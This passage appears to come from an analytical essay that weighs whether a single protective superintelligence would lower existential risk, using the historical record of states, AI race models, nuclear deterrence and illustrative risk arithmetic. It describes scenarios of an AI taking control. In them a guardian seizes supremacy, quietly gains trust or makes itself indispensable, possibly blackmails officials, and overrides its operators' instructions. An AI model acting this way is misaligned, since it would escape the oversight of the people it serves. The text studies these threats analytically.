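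People might want a guardian that they could correct but nobody could capture. These requirements conflict, because any way for people to change its goals is also a way for the wrong people to change them. Requiring many separate groups to agree would make capture harder, but would also make it easier for one group to block a necessary correction.

### Evidence from inside states

Evidence on polarity comes from comparing systems in which several governments can use force independently. Under a protective superintelligence, no government could do this, so the more relevant evidence is about how governments treat people who cannot resist them and when those people rebel.

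Polarity data leave out much of this harm. The famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward, from 1959 to 1961, killed at least 15 million people and perhaps more than 30 million. Government policy was a main cause, but the famine does not appear in any count of wars. Goldstein also notes that most of the fighting and casualties in today's wars come from civil wars rather than wars between states.

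Researchers also have far more cases of government to study than periods of polarity. By the usual count there have been only three such periods since 1495, but hundreds of states, with good and bad rulers and many kinds of constitution. These cases influence one another too, but they still give researchers many more chances to separate one cause from another.

The historical evidence would apply imperfectly to a protective superintelligence, and it could mislead us in either direction. Human rulers need taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which gives them some reason to keep people alive and productive. Mohseni cites an argument by Jan Kulveit and colleagues that states have served human interests partly because they relied on human labor and thought, and that automation would end that reliance. A superintelligence that didn't need people could therefore be worse than the historical record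 suggests.

On the other hand, many rulers have killed people because they feared a coup or a rebellion, and a guardian that nobody could overthrow would have less reason to fear either. It would also have no relatives to enrich. We do not know which difference matters more.

Once a guardian is fully established, evidence on civil war should count for less than evidence on misrule. Goldstein cites research showing that states with weak institutions are especially vulnerable to civil war, and a guardian's institutions would be strong. Rebellion is more likely while the guardian is still gaining control, when some armed groups can hope to stop it.

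A human group might also control the AI, at least at first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the few people in charge of a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. Katzke and Futerman want a superintelligence to have principles that override its operators' instructions, so that it could refuse an illegal order as soldiers can. The history of coups and dictatorships is directly relevant here because the rulers would still be human.

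### The approach of a guardian as a shift in power

Until a guardian gained full control, independent states would still have armies. The bargaining account of war, in which rapid shifts in power make promises hard to believe, would therefore apply in full, and a guardian's rise would be the most extreme shift possible.

Suppose two equally strong states share an income worth 1,000, of which 100 arrives this year. One of them will have an unbeatable AI next year. That state can offer its rival all of this year's income, but it cannot prove that it will share anything later. The rival can expect 500 from a war now, minus the cost of fighting. If it doesn't trust promises about later years, it will prefer war unless fighting costs more than 400.

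Now suppose the rival thinks there is a probability $q$ that the AI will protect everyone fairly, in which case the rival will keep half of the total income. Peace is then worth $500q+100(1-q)$, and a war that costs $c$ is worth $500-c$. The rival prefers peace if

$$q>1-\frac{c}{400}.$$

If war costs 100, the rival has to be more than 75 percent sure that the guardian is fair, but only 25 percent sure if war costs 300. The danger is therefore lowest when war is very costly, outsiders can check the AI's goals, or both. A guardian whose goals everyone could verify would solve the commitment problem, but nobody can yet verify an AI's goals that reliably.

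*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that even if an agreement solved the problem of losing control of AI, rapid feedback in AI development could still upset the balance of power. It suggests two kinds of guarantee, which computer hardware might help enforce. One would keep AI from significantly changing the balance among the major states. The other would let the balance change but prevent any state's AI from threatening the sovereignty of others, especially by undermining their nuclear deterrents. Either guarantee would preserve a world of several powers, so a guardian could gain supremacy only if states agreed to give up the guarantee.

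Katzke and Futerman apply similar reasoning to a race between the United States and China. Supporters of a race believe that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both claims for the sake of argument, and conclude that each government should then regard the other's project as a threat to its survival and may attack before the project succeeds.

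They do not think the attacker would have to start an all-out nuclear war. It might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles against data centers and chip factories, and hope the other side would also want to keep the war limited. In a war game they cite, players who were behind in the race regularly entered direct military conflict with others, though people may take risks in a game that they would not take in office.

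Secrecy would not solve the problem. The leader loses its lead if rivals can steal the research, but preventing theft gives them more reason to attack. Putting everything in one well-guarded place would also make the project easier to destroy in a single strike.

States have bombed nuclear facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which had nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear program in the 1960s but did not. These cases suggest that governments are willing to use force to prevent a shift in power when they do not expect disastrous retaliation. They are weaker evidence of what a government would do if it expected to lose its independence permanently.

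Karl Mueller, in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders will act on their beliefs about AI, whether or not those beliefs are right. He adds that China might not attack at all, because it could let the United States build advanced AI first and then copy it, expecting to put it to better use. Defenders could make attacks harder, threaten retaliation or offer reassurance, but some cyberattacks cost so little that a state might try them even with a small chance of success.

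In the same volume, Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty about who is ahead would be more dangerous than the arrival of advanced AI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it makes developers cut corners. In the bargaining account, both can be right, because less secrecy makes war less likely but a faster shift in power makes it more likely.

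### Whether states would rather race or hold back

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and holding back as a *trust dilemma*. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same, which is not true in a prisoner's dilemma. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above one in nine. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that chance would have to be above one half.

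They also show how a government could knowingly risk everyone's survival. Suppose the United States thinks its own project has a 10 percent chance of escaping control, but that China has a 20 percent chance of building superintelligence if the United States holds back. If the United States considers these outcomes equally bad and cares only about its own survival, it will go ahead.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that a trust dilemma is only one of four possibilities. Its model compares the harm of losing control with the benefit of winning, and accounts for how far apart the two states are.

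- If losing control would be costly enough, both states stop.
- At somewhat lower costs, each stops only if it trusts the other to stop.
- In some cases the leader stops while the state behind it races to catch up.
- If the states are nearly equal and the perceived cost is low enough, both race.

Some balance-of-power theorists consider near equality safest, but in this model it makes racing most tempting, because giving up a little safety could decide who wins. Both claims could be true, since powers with equal armies may be deterred from attacking each other and still be drawn into a race if their laboratories are also equal. A world of several powers could therefore be fairly stable before superintelligence is within reach and much less stable just before someone achieves it.

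### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Fearon doubts that advanced AI would let one state dominate another that has nuclear weapons. He says that before these weapons existed, war between major powers was like a wrestling match, in which size and strength mattered most. Now it is more like an auction, won by the side willing to run the higher risk of nuclear destruction. So even if AI made the United States or China much richer, neither could safely invade even North Korea.

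To escape this situation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's weapons or an almost perfect defense. A first strike would have to succeed against submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores at the same time, and nobody could test it beforehand. If the attacker had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 200 targets, its chance of destroying them all would be only 13 percent. Even at 99.9 percent per target, it would be 82 percent.

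A defender has many ways to respond. It can build decoys and missiles that change course at random. If AI made the oceans transparent, submarines could move to large inland lakes such as Lake Baikal or Lake Superior. A state could even smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defenses. In 2011, Monteiro still listed a chance at a successful first strike against Russia among America's advantages, so the fear of losing a deterrent is older than the prospect of superintelligence.

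The calculation for 200 targets would not apply to an attack that disabled them all at once, such as one on the command system they share. Fearon would keep that system physically separate from outside networks and protect its messages with strong encryption. He admits he does not know what a state could do if an AI could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge. Rendall and colleagues object that a danger can be likely even if it is hard to imagine in detail.

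A more basic limit for our question is that Fearon mainly considers states that use AI against other states. He says he has no considered view on AIs with their own agency, and a guardian would be one. It might never need to destroy a missile, because it could spend years gaining people's trust or making itself indispensable.

If Fearon is right, a guardian probably could not take control of nuclear-armed states by force. Its builders would have to persuade those states to accept it, or settle for something closer to a very strong unipole. Much more of the historical evidence would apply to such a unipole, including Monteiro's warning about wars with weaker states, but it would protect less completely. If Fearon is wrong, a guardian could gain full control, and we could learn little from the evidence on polarity about what it did afterward. Rivals who thought he was wrong would have the strongest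 reason to attack before the guardian was ready.

Restoring deterrence could be dangerous too. Bombs hidden in foreign cities might prevent conquest, but they could go off by accident or fall into the wrong hands. Fearon is more worried that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological weapons. That risk might continue even if no great power ever attacked another.

### How much risk the historical evidence could offset

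We can put these judgments into a rough calculation. The reduction in existential risk that the evidence on states supports is

$$R\times s\times e\times t.$$

Here $R$ is total existential risk over a century without a guardian, and $s$ is the share of it that comes through great-power conflict. The effect of concentrated power, $e$, is the proportion by which it reduces that share, and $t$ is the degree to which the effect would transfer to a guardian. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they are 10 percent, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. Then

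$$0.10\times0.3\times0.5\times0.4=0.006,$$

or 0.6 percentage points. That is the most added risk from the guardian itself that this evidence could offset. The added risk includes a war during the transition, a permanent tyranny and a failure of alignment.

| Change to the example | Risk reduction in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.6 |
| Total risk is 20 percent | 1.2 |
| Great-power conflict accounts for 0.1 of the risk | 0.2 |
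| Great-power conflict accounts for 0.6 of the risk | 1.2 |
| Concentrated power has an effect of 0.8 | 0.96 |
| Concentrated power has no effect | 0 |
| Concentrated power makes conflict worse, with an effect of −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Only 0.1 of the effect transfers | 0.15 |
| All of the effect transfers | 1.5 |
| All inputs are favorable (20 percent, 0.6, 0.8 and 1) | 9.6 |
| All inputs are unfavorable but positive (5 percent, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1) | 0.01 |

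The historical tests were meant to supply a value for the effect of concentrated power, but Thompson and Levy got opposite results on whether the effect is even positive. Someone who gave a 50 percent chance to an effect of 0.5, a 30 percent chance to no effect and a 20 percent chance to an effect of −0.5 would expect an average effect of 0.15, which would reduce the risk by only 0.18 points.

If we assume that a guardian could prevent great-power war completely, the gain would be the whole of $R\times s$, or 3 points. A supporter of a guardian might therefore object that 0.4 is much too low for the transfer, but the higher figure would come entirely from our assumption, not from the history of hegemons. A guardian that removed nine tenths of all existential risk, including pandemics, would save 9 points, of which the historical evidence supports only 0.6.

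Roussel and colleagues report that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5 percent, and that between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers in a large survey saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. In their model, a state that races has a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The 5 and 15 percent risks are about 8 and 25 times the 0.6 percentage points in the example.

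However, only the difference in AI risk between the two worlds matters, because several powers would probably build superintelligence too. If the risk from AI were 5 percent with a guardian and 4.5 percent without one, the guardian would add 0.5 percentage points, slightly less than the benefit suggested by the evidence could offset. If a single careful project were safer than a race among several, the guardian might add no risk from AI, though it could still become a tyranny.

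The length of the period also matters. Suppose the risk without a guardian stays at 10 percent every century, and a guardian lowers it to 9.4 percent. Over a thousand years, the chance of survival rises from 34.9 to 37.3 percent, which would offset a one-time risk of about 6.4 percent from creating the guardian. But that assumes the guardian adds no risk afterward. A 0.01 percent yearly chance of it turning bad would cancel the entire gain.
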